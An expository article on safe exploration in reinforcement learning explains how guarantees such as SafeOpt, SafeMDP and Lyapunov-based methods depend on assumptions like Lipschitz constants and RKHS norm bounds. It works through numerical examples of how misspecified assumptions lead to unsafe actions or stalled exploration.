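# Safe exploration guarantees and what happens when their assumptions about the environment are wrong

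## Why every safe exploration guarantee needs an assumption

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial in an unfamiliar environment without taking an unacceptable action. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, tries actions and learns from the results how to earn a high reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent discovers that an action is bad by taking it. This is tolerable in a video game but much less acceptable when flying a drone or choosing a drug dose, so researchers have built algorithms with a proof that the agent will never take a bad action, or will do so only with some small probability. Each proof relies on an assumption about the environment, for example that it is smooth or that mistakes in it are reversible. An assumption like this, made before learning starts, is called a structural prior.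 Misspecification occurs when the true environment does not satisfy it.

### Safe during learning, and safe only afterwards

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a rover on Mars. The squares of the map are the states, moves between squares are the actions, and the scientific value of a square is the reward. A function g gives the safety of each square, and the rover must never enter a square where g is below a threshold h. For example, g could be the number of degrees by which the local slope is below the slope at which the rover tips over, and h could be 5. The rover knows h but has to learn g as it explores.

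Much work on safe reinforcement learning requires only that the policy (the rule for choosing an action in each state) be safe once training ends. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between this requirement and safety during training. It studies language models trained on human judgments, with helpfulness as the reward and harmlessness as the constraint. It requires every policy the algorithm runs to meet the constraints, including the slightly altered policies run only to find the direction of the next update.

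Chen and colleagues compared their method with a primal-dual method, which attaches a penalty to each constraint and raises the penalty once the policy has broken it. Because it reacts to violations, a primal-dual method can break constraints many times before it ends at a permitted policy. In an artificial problem with six states and three constraints, 66.6% of the policies it went through broke a constraint when feedback was fairly clean, and 68.9% did when feedback was noisy. When it was used to tune a small language model, the figure was 43.5%. Chen and colleagues' method, which stays away from each boundary and takes shorter steps as it gets closer, produced no violating policy in either setting. But it earned less reward, raising helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method reached 2.94.

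Unlike the rover's constraint, which applies to every square it enters, this constraint applies to a policy's average behaviour, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally give a harmful reply. The experiment also used simulated human judges whose answers followed a choice model that the proof allows for, so the results only show how the method performs when the guarantee's assumptions about feedback are true.

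### Measures of smoothness

The rover can't infer the slope of the next square from the slope under its wheels without an assumption that relates the two. The simplest is a value for the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which a function can change per unit of distance. If we assume that L is 2 degrees per metre and the safety margin is 11 degrees here, the margin is at least 5 degrees everywhere within 3 metres, so the rover may go there. If L is actually 4 degrees per metre, the margin 3 metres away could be −1 degree, in which case the rover would tip over.

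Many algorithms instead use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. After readings of 11 and 9 on two nearby squares, it might give 10 ± 1 for the square between them and 8 ± 6 for a square far away. The kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the values at any two places are correlated, determines how quickly the uncertainty grows with distance.

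A Gaussian process's uncertainty describes a belief about the unknown function, but a safety proof needs a bound that holds for the actual function. Proofs get this bound by assuming an upper limit B on the function's RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) norm, which measures how complex the function is relative to the chosen kernel. With a bell-shaped kernel of height 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1, while a function that swings from −1 to +1 within two kernel widths has a norm of about 1.65. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that setting B too high makes the algorithm overly cautious, while setting it too low may let it do something unsafe. Assuming a bounded norm also differs from assuming that the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains that such draws are slightly rougher than functions in the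 RKHS and belong to a somewhat larger space.

### What the failure probability covers

Murali and colleagues assume that measurement noise averages out to zero and has thin tails, that the rover starts in a safe seed set (a set of states that it knows to be safe), and that g is Lipschitz with a known constant L. They then prove that g stays at or above h at every time step with probability at least 1 − δ. Guarantees in this field nearly all have that shape:

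*If assumption A holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent takes no unsafe action.*

The assumption A varies between guarantees. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, Gaussian noise, a cautious policy that is safe from the outset, and a set of candidate models that contains the true dynamics.

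Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the probability ranges over the process that generates the data, while the unknown function stays fixed. This makes δ much narrower than the overall chance that something goes wrong. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the rover could be rerun on the same terrain with fresh sensor noise each time. At least 95% of runs would be safe in the long run if A is true of that terrain, but every run could fail if A is false.

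Murali and colleagues estimate g at a square by averaging the readings within some radius λ, and they allow for an error that is the sum of two terms. The first, Lλ, is the most that g can change over that radius. The second accounts for sensor noise, and only this term depends on δ. Choosing a smaller δ makes the second term larger but does not correct the first if L is too small.

Safety guarantees need an assumption about the environment even when there is no noise. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) considers a setting where each action has one fixed outcome, which the agent observes exactly. Safety then follows with certainty from the Lipschitz constants and a safe seed set, but only if the constants are valid. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023)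 discusses SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best input to an unknown function while trying only inputs it certifies as safe. With perfect measurements, SafeOpt's guarantee becomes deterministic but still depends on the bound B, and designers have no reliable way to choose its value. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a bound.

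Suppose a designer is 90% sure of L and sets δ = 0.01. The strongest bound the theorem then supports on the chance of an unsafe action is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%. Cutting δ to one in a million lowers the bound to just over 10%. Past a certain point, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that A is false, which no theorem of this form can quantify.

It also matters whether δ covers a whole run or a single step. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn against confusing the two. If every step carried an independent risk of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 steps would stay safe with probability 37%, and an endless run would certainly fail. Chen and colleagues' guarantee is per iteration, so T iterations are safe with probability at least 1 − Tδ. To guarantee 95% over 2,000 iterations, δ can be at most 0.000025.

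### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a small example to show why a cleverer algorithm cannot remove the need for an assumption about the environment. An agent starts in a state with two actions it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where reward is low forever. Neither place has an exit, and nothing in the start state distinguishes the two actions.

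Two environments can differ only in which action leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. The agent has seen the same thing in both before its first move, so it picks action 1 with the same probability p in both. It therefore enters Hell with probability 1 − p in the environment where action 1 leads to Heaven, and with probability p in the other. These probabilities add up to one, so in at least one of the environments the chance of Hell is a half or more, whatever the algorithm. Regret is the reward lost relative to a reference policy, here one that goes to Heaven. Over T steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Plaut and colleagues put the regret of entering Hell at T − 1, which is close to the maximum possible. Better learning from data cannot help, because the agent gets its first informative observation only after it has made the one choice that matters.

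Letting an agent refuse to act helps it less than one might hope. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that in each round either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 and may be arbitrarily negative. They also assume that the reward for committing is smooth, changing by at most L per unit of distance, and that it is positive at one familiar input. Suppose that in a run of T rounds every input lies at distance T from the familiar one. Under these assumptions, the reward for committing there could be either 1 or 1 − LT. If the two are equally likely, an agent that ever commits loses at least (LT − 1)/2 on average compared with the better choice, and an agent that never commits loses T/2. Either way, the loss grows in proportion to T. The agent learns nothing by abstaining, and the smoothness bound is of little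 use when the only evidence comes from an input far from those it faces.

### Three kinds of escape

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make the problem solvable into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and outside help.

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that errors are recoverable. Either the experimenter resets the agent to the start at intervals, or every state is reachable from every other. Under either assumption, the agent can try every action, recover from the bad ones, and learn to avoid them. A less visible version puts the assumption in the scoring rather than the environment, by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) acknowledges that under this standard an agent that walked into an inescapable "hell" state counts as optimal.

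Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what happens in dangerous environments to an agent that is certain to become optimal, by that forgiving standard, in any computable environment. Such an agent can never stop testing alternatives, because in some computable environment the better reward lies behind a sequence of actions that it has not tried lately. From this they prove that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so confined that it can no longer destroy itself, which they call incapacitated. The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. The result also concerns the infinite long run, so it does not predict when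 any particular system will be destroyed or incapacitated. It does rule out a learner that is sure to become optimal in every computable environment and also sure to survive, unharmed and unconfined, in the dangerous ones.

Prior knowledge gives the agent some information about safety before it acts. In the work that Plaut and colleagues survey, the agent knows either the exact safety constraint or a policy that is safe throughout. Smoothness bounds, sets of candidate models and safe seed sets are weaker forms of prior knowledge. Bıyık and colleagues and Roderick and colleagues both observe that the agent needs some safety information about its starting point. Without any, it cannot choose a first action it knows to be safe, and later inference cannot make up for that.

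An agent can get outside help from a mentor, a person or trusted policy that it can ask which action to take. Plaut and colleagues use a mentor in an algorithm that asks less and less often as it learns. A mentor does not remove the need for structure, because the agent can stop asking only if it can apply an answer from one state to similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization, and they cite a theorem that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without it, even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

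### Why a safe region cannot grow without a link to the outside

The same requirement appears when there is no mentor. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) set out to prove that some kind of continuity assumption is necessary. They say that almost every method in the field makes one, and that earlier authors defended it only by intuition.

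The environment is deterministic and moves in discrete steps, so taking action u in state x always leads to the same next state, f(x, u). The agent does not know f, but it has an uncertain model that assigns each state-action pair a set of possible next states. The model is well-calibrated if the true next state is always in that set. A feasible zone is a collection of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the safety constraint and every possible next state under the model is also a state in the zone. An agent that uses only these pairs can continue forever without violating the constraint. The maximum feasible zone is the union of all feasible zones under a given model.

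The theorem states that a feasible zone Z is smaller than the maximum one if and only if there is some further collection of pairs outside Z whose states all satisfy the constraint and whose possible next states all lie in Z or in the new collection. If Z is smaller, the pairs it is missing from the maximum zone form such a collection. Conversely, if such a collection exists, Z together with it meets both conditions for a feasible zone, so the maximum zone must contain them both and is therefore larger than Z.

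The key result is a corollary. If Z is already the maximum zone under the agent's present model but can grow under a second model, then for some pair outside Z, the present model allows a next state that the second model excludes. To see why, take the collection of pairs that lets Z grow under the second model. It cannot do so under the present model, because Z is already at its maximum there. The collection's states satisfy the constraint regardless of the model, so the other condition must fail, which means that for some pair in the collection, the present model allows a next state outside both Z and the collection. The second model excludes that next state, since the collection meets both conditions under it.

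Suppose the rover knows only that driving east from square 3 leads either to square 4 or into a crater. The possible crater puts this move outside the safe zone. To add the move to the zone, the rover must rule out the crater without making the move. Its data come only from moves it has already certified as safe, such as driving east from squares 1 and 2. Unless those moves provide information about what happens at square 3, the safe zone can never grow.

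Yang and colleagues conclude that the environment must have some form of continuity, and they adopt the usual Lipschitz assumption and build an exploration algorithm on it. Their proof, which covers deterministic environments with fixed constraints on the state, shows only that the zone cannot grow unless the agent can rule out possibilities beyond it. They argue in prose that this requires continuity, but do not prove it, and continuity is one of several ways to meet the requirement. For example, if a designer knew the equations of motion except for a single coefficient, data from inside the zone could determine that coefficient everywhere, even if the equations contained a sudden jump.

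Roderick and colleagues work out an alternative for environments with random outcomes. A tightrope walker practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The two ropes may be far apart, but the same step has the same effect on either, so an agent given this analogy in advance can learn on the low rope what will happen on the high one. The analogy could also be described as a new notion of distance, under which the ropes are close and the dynamics are continuous, which shows how much of the assumption lies in the choice of distance. Under either description, the designer supplies the link instead of the agent discovering it by exploring, and safety depends on the link being right.

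### The assumptions in use

Bayesian agents spread probability over many candidate environments and update it as observations come in. Cohen and colleagues note that such an agent gives a hypothesis zero probability only if the hypothesis is false or its probability started at zero. These agents therefore add another assumption, called realizability, which is that the true environment starts with nonzero probability. Methods usually combine several of the assumptions below.

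| Assumption | What the designer supplies | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | A Lipschitz constant or a bound on the RKHS norm | A measurement at one point certifies points near it, as in Murali and colleagues |
| Dynamics | A set of models that contains the true one | The agent can plan against the worst model in the set, as in Wendl and colleagues |
| Starting points | A safe seed set or a safe initial policy | A first action that is safe, and a place to return to, as in Bıyık and colleagues |
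| Recoverability | Resets, or a route back from every state | The agent can afford to try everything once, the premise that Cohen and colleagues attack |
| Prior over models | A prior that gives the true environment positive probability | Evidence never eliminates the truth, so beliefs can settle on it |

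## How a safe region grows from known safe points

A smoothness bound and a seed set are enough to build a safe region that grows as data come in. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard method, SafeOpt. One of its test problems was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for rats with spinal cord injuries. A good pattern produces strong muscle activity, while a bad one is often painful and harms rehabilitation. Each pattern is an input x, and trying it returns the muscle response f(x) plus measurement noise. SafeOpt looks for the pattern with the highest response, but every pattern it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is the lowest acceptable response. The set of patterns is finite, and trying one does not limit which can come next.

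### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt begins with a safe seed set S₀. In each round it fits a Gaussian process to the readings so far. The process's prediction at an input x is its posterior mean μ(x), and its uncertainty there is its posterior standard deviation σ(x). SafeOpt then computes the interval

μ(x) ± β σ(x),

where β is a multiplier meant to make the interval wide enough to contain f(x). It keeps only the part of this interval that overlaps with the intervals from all earlier rounds, so the lower bound ℓ(x) can only rise and the upper bound u(x) can only fall. For seed inputs, the lower bound starts at h.

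SafeOpt then enlarges the safe set. A new input x′ joins if some input x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

This is the same calculation as for the rover's safety margin, except that it starts from the lower bound ℓ(x) because the exact value of f(x) is unknown.

A safe input is worth trying if it might be the best one or might help the safe set grow. An input could be the best if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. Sui and colleagues call such inputs potential maximizers. An input could help the set grow if a reading as high as its upper bound would certify at least one new input as safe. These inputs are called potential expanders. SafeOpt considers both groups and tries the input with the widest interval.

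Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that always tries the safe input with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it neglected inputs at the edge of the safe set, whose values were only slightly above h. Trying those inputs was the only way to extend the set.

### Where the norm bound enters

The guarantee depends on β being large enough. Fiedler and colleagues give the formula that most analyses of SafeOpt now use, which Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017. With the designer's bound B in place of the unknown RKHS norm of f, it is

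β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R measures the size of the noise, δ is the permitted failure probability, and γ is the most information that the readings so far could have provided about the function.

Suppose B = 2, R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05. The second term is then 0.53 and β is 2.53. Cutting δ to one in a million raises β only to 2.70, but increasing B to 10 raises it to 10.53. When measurements are fairly precise, β therefore depends mostly on B, the designer's judgment of how complex the function is.

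The formula in the original SafeOpt paper gives much wider intervals. It multiplies σ(x) by the square root of 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ), where t is the round and B now bounds the square of the norm. With the same numbers, the multiplier in round 100 is about 1,150, which would make the interval too wide to allow any exploration. Fiedler and colleagues report that implementations have instead used constants such as 2, 3 or 4, and that this invalidates the theoretical guarantee. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) acknowledges that a constant multiplier roughly limits the chance of failure per iteration instead of over the whole run.

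### The proof by induction

The same paper extends SafeOpt to several safety constraints and gives the safety proof by induction. For a single constraint, the proof is as follows.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, f(x) lies within its interval for every input and in every round. This step uses the norm bound B, the choice of kernel and the assumption about noise.
2. Every input in S₀ is safe. This is the seed assumption, which also justifies starting the lower bounds of those inputs at h.
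3. Suppose the safe set contained only safe inputs in the last round, and x′ now joins it because of x. By the Lipschitz assumption, f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · distance(x, x′). By step 1, f(x) ≥ ℓ(x), so f(x′) ≥ ℓ(x) − L · distance(x, x′). The certification rule requires the right-hand side to be at least h, so x′ is safe.
4. SafeOpt tries only inputs in the safe set, so it never tries an unsafe one.

The only randomness is the noise in step 1. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig point out that an adversary could have chosen the function, as long as its norm is at most B. Later sections examine what happens when the Lipschitz and seed assumptions are false.

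Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig also prove that the algorithm stays safe without L if it certifies x′ only when the lower bound at x′ itself is at least h. The proof then doesn't need step 3 and relies entirely on step 1. It still assumes smoothness through the kernel and B.

### A worked example

Suppose the inputs lie on a line at intervals of 0.5, the threshold h is 0, and the seed is x = 0. The function equals 3 up to x = 4 and then falls by 2 per unit, so it reaches 0 at x = 5.5 and is −1 at x = 6. Its true Lipschitz constant is 2, and the designer sets L = 2. Measurements have no noise, so the lower bound at a measured input x is f(x), and the measurement certifies as safe every input within f(x)/2 of x. The agent measures the farthest certified input each time.

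| Input measured | f(x) | Distance certified beyond it | Safe region extends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

The region stops exactly at the edge because the function falls there at the fastest rate that L allows. If the function fell by only 1 per unit after x = 4, it would reach 0 at x = 7, but the region would stop at 6.5. The function's value there would be 0.5, which is only enough to certify inputs within 0.25, and the next input is farther away than that.

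Noise also makes the region smaller. Sui and colleagues subtract ε from every value before applying the rule, which gives the largest region that any algorithm could certify if it could learn f only to within an error of ε. With ε = 0.5, the region in the example grows to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then stops, leaving out the safe input at 5.5. They prove that, after a finite number of rounds, SafeOpt finds an input whose value is within ε of the best in this reachable region.

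The best input overall may lie outside the region SafeOpt can certify as safe. If the function turned upward at x = 6 and climbed to 7 at x = 10, SafeOpt would never find that higher value, because measurements on the near side of the dip cannot certify any input on the far side.

### Evidence from experiments

In their first experiment, Sui and colleagues gave SafeOpt a model that matched the problem. They drew 100 functions from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, estimated L from the slopes of functions drawn in the same way, and ran SafeOpt from 100 safe starting points on each function. SafeOpt very rarely tried an input whose value was below the safety threshold, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule did so regularly. In the spinal cord problem, they fitted the kernel to data from 351 stimulations, so SafeOpt started with information about smoothness that a new experiment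 would not have. Both results are good evidence that SafeOpt works when its assumptions hold, but they do not test those assumptions.

In a harder test, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig used the algorithm to tune two controller settings on a real, small quadrotor drone. The range it could search included settings certain to cause a crash. They counted a setting as unsafe if it performed significantly worse than the poor but stable initial controller. In 30 trials, the algorithm tried no unsafe setting and found a much better controller. However, they had chosen the kernel's parameters by hand, dropped L and fixed β at 2. The theorem therefore does not cover this result, which depended a good deal on their judgment of how quickly the drone's performance would change with the settings.

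### When actions move the agent

SafeOpt can jump to any input that it has certified, but a rover has to drive there. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapt the method to this case in an algorithm called SafeMDP. The rover knows which square each move leads to, but not which squares are safe. It may enter a new square only if

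- the Lipschitz rule certifies the square,
- one move from the current safe set leads there, and
- a path through certified squares leads back to that set.

The path back can take any number of moves. Similarly, the rover must be able to get from any square in the seed set to any other without leaving the set. A single safe square where the rover can stay put is enough for a seed set.

Suppose the inputs in the worked example are squares along a track, with a ledge between 2 and 2.5 that the rover can drop down but not climb. Every square up to 5.5 still meets the threshold, but SafeMDP stops at 2 unless the rover has another way back. Requiring a way back is stricter than avoiding harm requires. The feasible zones of Yang and colleagues, for example, require only that the agent can continue safely forever, which the rover could do below the ledge. But the stricter requirement ensures that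 the rover never loses access to places it has yet to explore.

Turchetta and colleagues simulated the rover on height data from a patch of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres. The patch had a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. One version ignored the need to return, and it soon reached a square with no safe path to its next target. Another planned return routes but ignored the safety constraint, so it treated every slope as passable, drove over the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A third respected both conditions but did not seek out expanders. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations as SafeMDP.

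This is strong evidence that the rover needs both safety and return, but weaker evidence that the guarantee would hold on Mars. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 and certified squares using the Gaussian process's intervals instead of L. They also report having to tune the kernel's parameters to get both safety and satisfactory exploration. A designer can do that on a map with known heights, but a rover on unknown ground cannot find out that its parameters are wrong without risking the accident they are meant to prevent. The safety threshold provided a margin that did not depend on the kernel, because it ruled out slopes above 25 degrees when the simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30.

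### Staying where the system is stable

A return path is harder to define for a machine such as a balancing robot, which moves continuously and can fall over while standing still. The designer may not know exactly how it responds to each action. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) replaces the path with a Lyapunov function v, which assigns a number to every state. It is zero at a goal state, such as standing upright and still, and positive everywhere else. A mechanical system's energy is often a good choice for v. If a policy lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most some value c, then a system that starts in one of those states never leaves them and eventually settles at the goal. Those states form a region of attraction.

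The true dynamics are unknown, so the agent cannot compute the next value of v exactly. It has a rough model from physics and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's errors. The method assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting prediction intervals contain the true next state for all states and actions at once. The agent uses the intervals to compute an upper bound on the next value of v and checks that this bound is lower than the current value.

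It can make this check only at the points of a grid, so it uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, the upper bound at each grid point must be below the present value by more than

(L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v) τ,

where L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy. This is the most that the drop in v can shrink between a grid point and a state nearby. If the constants are 1, 1.2 and 2 and τ is 0.01, v must fall by more than 0.046 at every grid point. Finer grids need less margin but more checks. With 100 points per dimension, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 checks and one with six needs a trillion.

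The agent starts with a policy that stabilizes the system in a small region around the goal. It may then try an unfamiliar action if the upper bound on v at the next state is at most c, because the current policy will bring the system back from there. New data narrow the intervals, so the agent can improve the policy and certify a larger region. To guarantee that exploration will succeed, Berkenkamp and colleagues also assume a bound on the RKHS norm, which enters β as it does in SafeOpt. Here the bound limits only the physics model's errors, so a designer with a good model can justify a smaller bound.

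In a test on a simulated pendulum balancing upright, the agent started with a physics model that had too low a mass and no friction. It collected 50 data points without letting the pendulum fall, and the region it certified at the end lay inside the true region of attraction. The experiment fixed β at 2, which gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all states at once.

### Faster computation, similar assumptions

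The time needed to compute a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, so twice as many readings take about eight times as long. A more recent algorithm, Murali and colleagues' CoLSAFE-MDP, is much faster because it estimates safety by averaging nearby readings instead. It keeps running totals for each square and updates only the squares within the averaging radius λ of a new reading, so each update takes the same time no matter how long the rover has been exploring.

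The algorithm otherwise closely follows SafeMDP and still needs a safe seed set and a known L. The safety proof is the same induction, except that its first step no longer needs a bound on the RKHS norm. Murali and colleagues argue that L is more intuitive to estimate from data than such a bound. But L now limits both the error from averaging and the change from one square to the next.

Dropping the norm bound also has a drawback, because the averaging error Lλ remains however many readings the rover takes. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, this error is 1, so the lower bound at x = 0 is 2 instead of 3, and the first step certifies inputs only up to 1 instead of 1.5. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations.

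On Martian terrain data, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds and never violated the safety constraint. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and violated it once. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the earlier method. However, they describe the map as a 40 by 40 grid, which has only 1,600 squares, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct squares. The earlier method also used a rule that stops expanding the safe set early, which would account for some of the difference.

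The speed-up is convincing, but the experiment provides little evidence about the assumption that safety depends on. Murali and colleagues set L to 0.08 for an artificial grid with random values and kept the same settings for Mars. On Mars, safety is the negative of the slope's tangent, so L = 0.08 means that the ground next to a level square can slope by at most about 4.6 degrees. They do not show that the terrain satisfies this limit. They say that their method inherits the assumptions of earlier ones and leave weakening them to future work.

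## What happens when the environment is less smooth than assumed

A designer who has to choose L or B without being able to check it may set it too high or too low. The two errors have very different consequences, as the worked example shows.

### The worked example with a wrong constant

In that example the function equals 3 up to x = 4 and then falls by 2 per unit, so its true Lipschitz constant is 2. The threshold is 0 and the inputs are 0.5 apart.

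| Assumed L | Safe region extends to, after each measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6 | Includes x = 6, where the function is −1 |
| 2 | 1.5, 3, 4.5, 5.5 | Stops at the true edge |
| 4 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 5 | Leaves out the safe input 5.5 |
| 7 | 0 | Never leaves the seed |

With L = 1, a reading of 3 certifies every input within 3 units as safe. The reading at 0 extends the safe region to 3, and the reading at 3 extends it to 6. The agent then tries x = 6 and breaks the constraint. It had no evidence of the drop, because both earlier readings were 3, as they would be for a flat function. The reading of −1 at x = 6 refutes L = 1, since a drop of 4 over 3 units needs a slope of at least 1.33, but the agent gets this evidence only by taking the unsafe action. The version of SafeOpt that Fiedler and colleagues describe never removes inputs from the safe set, so x = 6 would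 stay in it even after the bad reading.

With L = 4, the agent needs ten measurements to reach 5, whereas with the correct constant it reached 5.5 in four. It then stalls, because the value at x = 5 is 1, which certifies only the next 0.25. With L = 7, a reading of 3 certifies 0.43 units, less than the distance to the next input. The agent can therefore become unsafe if L is too low, or explore too little if L is too high. An agent that stalls also cannot tell whether it has reached a real edge of the safe region or its L is too high.

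Some underestimates of L do no harm, so a run without accidents is weak evidence that L was right. In this example, the nearest unsafe input is x = 6, and a reading of 3 at x = 4 certifies it as safe only if L is 1.5 or less. Exploration with any larger L would still have stopped at 5.5.

### A norm bound that is too small

The bound B on the function's RKHS norm serves a similar purpose to L. If the kernel's maximum value is 1, the function's absolute value never exceeds its RKHS norm, so setting B = 2.5 assumes that there is no pit deeper than 2.5. Even without noise, the Gaussian process's prediction at x can be wrong by as much as the true norm times σ(x). If the true norm is 10, intervals based on B = 2.5 can be too narrow by a factor of four.

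Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect on safety using 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10 under a bell-shaped kernel. They set each threshold slightly below the function's average value so that some inputs were unsafe. They gave SafeOpt the correct kernel and a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope they found, so the most likely cause of any failure was the interval multiplier β. They ran each version 10,000 times on each function, with fresh noise each time. Where they computed β from a norm bound, they set δ to 0.01, which allows violations in 1% of runs.

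| How they set β | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs with a violation, average function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 of 10,000 | 3.95% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| From B = 2.5 | 1,338 of 10,000 | 0.86% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| From B = 10, the true norm | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| From B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7% |

Final performance is the function's value at the input the algorithm rates best at the end, scaled so that the threshold is 0% and the maximum is 100%.

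The theorem guarantees 99% safety on every function that satisfies its assumptions, so the relevant column is the one for the worst function. With a bound of 2.5, the failure rate on that function was 13 times the permitted 1%. Averaged over the 100 functions, the failure rate was only 0.86%, so a tester who reported only averages would have approved a norm bound four times too small.

With the correct bound, a million runs produced no violations, far better than the guaranteed 99%, but almost a third never started exploring. Doubling the bound kept more than two thirds from exploring. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) shows the same dilemma in a toy example, where SafeOpt either explores too little or tries unsafe inputs. Fiedler and colleagues tested artificial functions, so the percentages don't carry over to a real drone or patient. But their test shows that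 a wrong β is enough to cause accidents even when the kernel and L are right.

In a separate test of the intervals alone, with β = 2, the intervals failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets on average. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the failures were concentrated in some functions. This failure rate is much higher than the accident rate because a wrong interval leads SafeOpt to an unsafe point only where the interval's lower end is above the threshold and the function is below it.

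### Why implementations used shortcuts

Researchers fixed β by hand for practical reasons. The original formula often made the intervals too wide for any exploration, and the newer one still contains the information term γ. As Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) explain in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, theory gives γ's growth rate for standard kernels, but an algorithm needs a specific value. Both formulas also need B, which designers have no reliable way to choose.

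Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) also dropped the Lipschitz constant L in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, because in practice it was one more parameter to tune.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe have since removed the difficulty with γ by replacing it with a quantity that the algorithm can compute from the inputs it has measured. For functions of norm 2, this gave values of β between 4.2 and 4.9 as δ went from 0.1 to 0.0001. These values are not much larger than the constants in common use, so a designer who knows B can use valid intervals in practice, and the remaining obstacle is knowing B.

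Fiedler and colleagues argue that SafeOpt with a β chosen out of habit is really a cautious optimizer. That may be good enough for a robot that can fall over without damage, where a few failures are acceptable in exchange for faster learning, but it is a poor fit for a medical treatment.

### A wrong length scale or kernel

Raising B is enough only if the kernel is right. A bell-shaped kernel has a length scale, the distance over which it treats function values as closely related. If the length scale is too long, the Gaussian process's confidence intervals are too narrow away from its data, much as SafeOpt certifies points too far away as safe when L is too small.

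Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe tested assumed length scales that were too short and too long, with B = 2. They took 50 random functions, drew 10,000 sets of 50 noisy readings from each, and checked whether the intervals contained the whole function. When the true length scale was 0.5 and the model assumed 0.2, the intervals never failed. When the true scale was 0.2 and the model assumed 0.5, the intervals failed more often than δ allowed for 2 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1, 6 at 0.01, 12 at 0.001 and 13 at 0.0001. More functions failed the test at smaller δ because the intervals hardly widened. The multiplier rose only from 3.88 to 4.64, while the permitted number of failures per function fell from 1,000 to 1.

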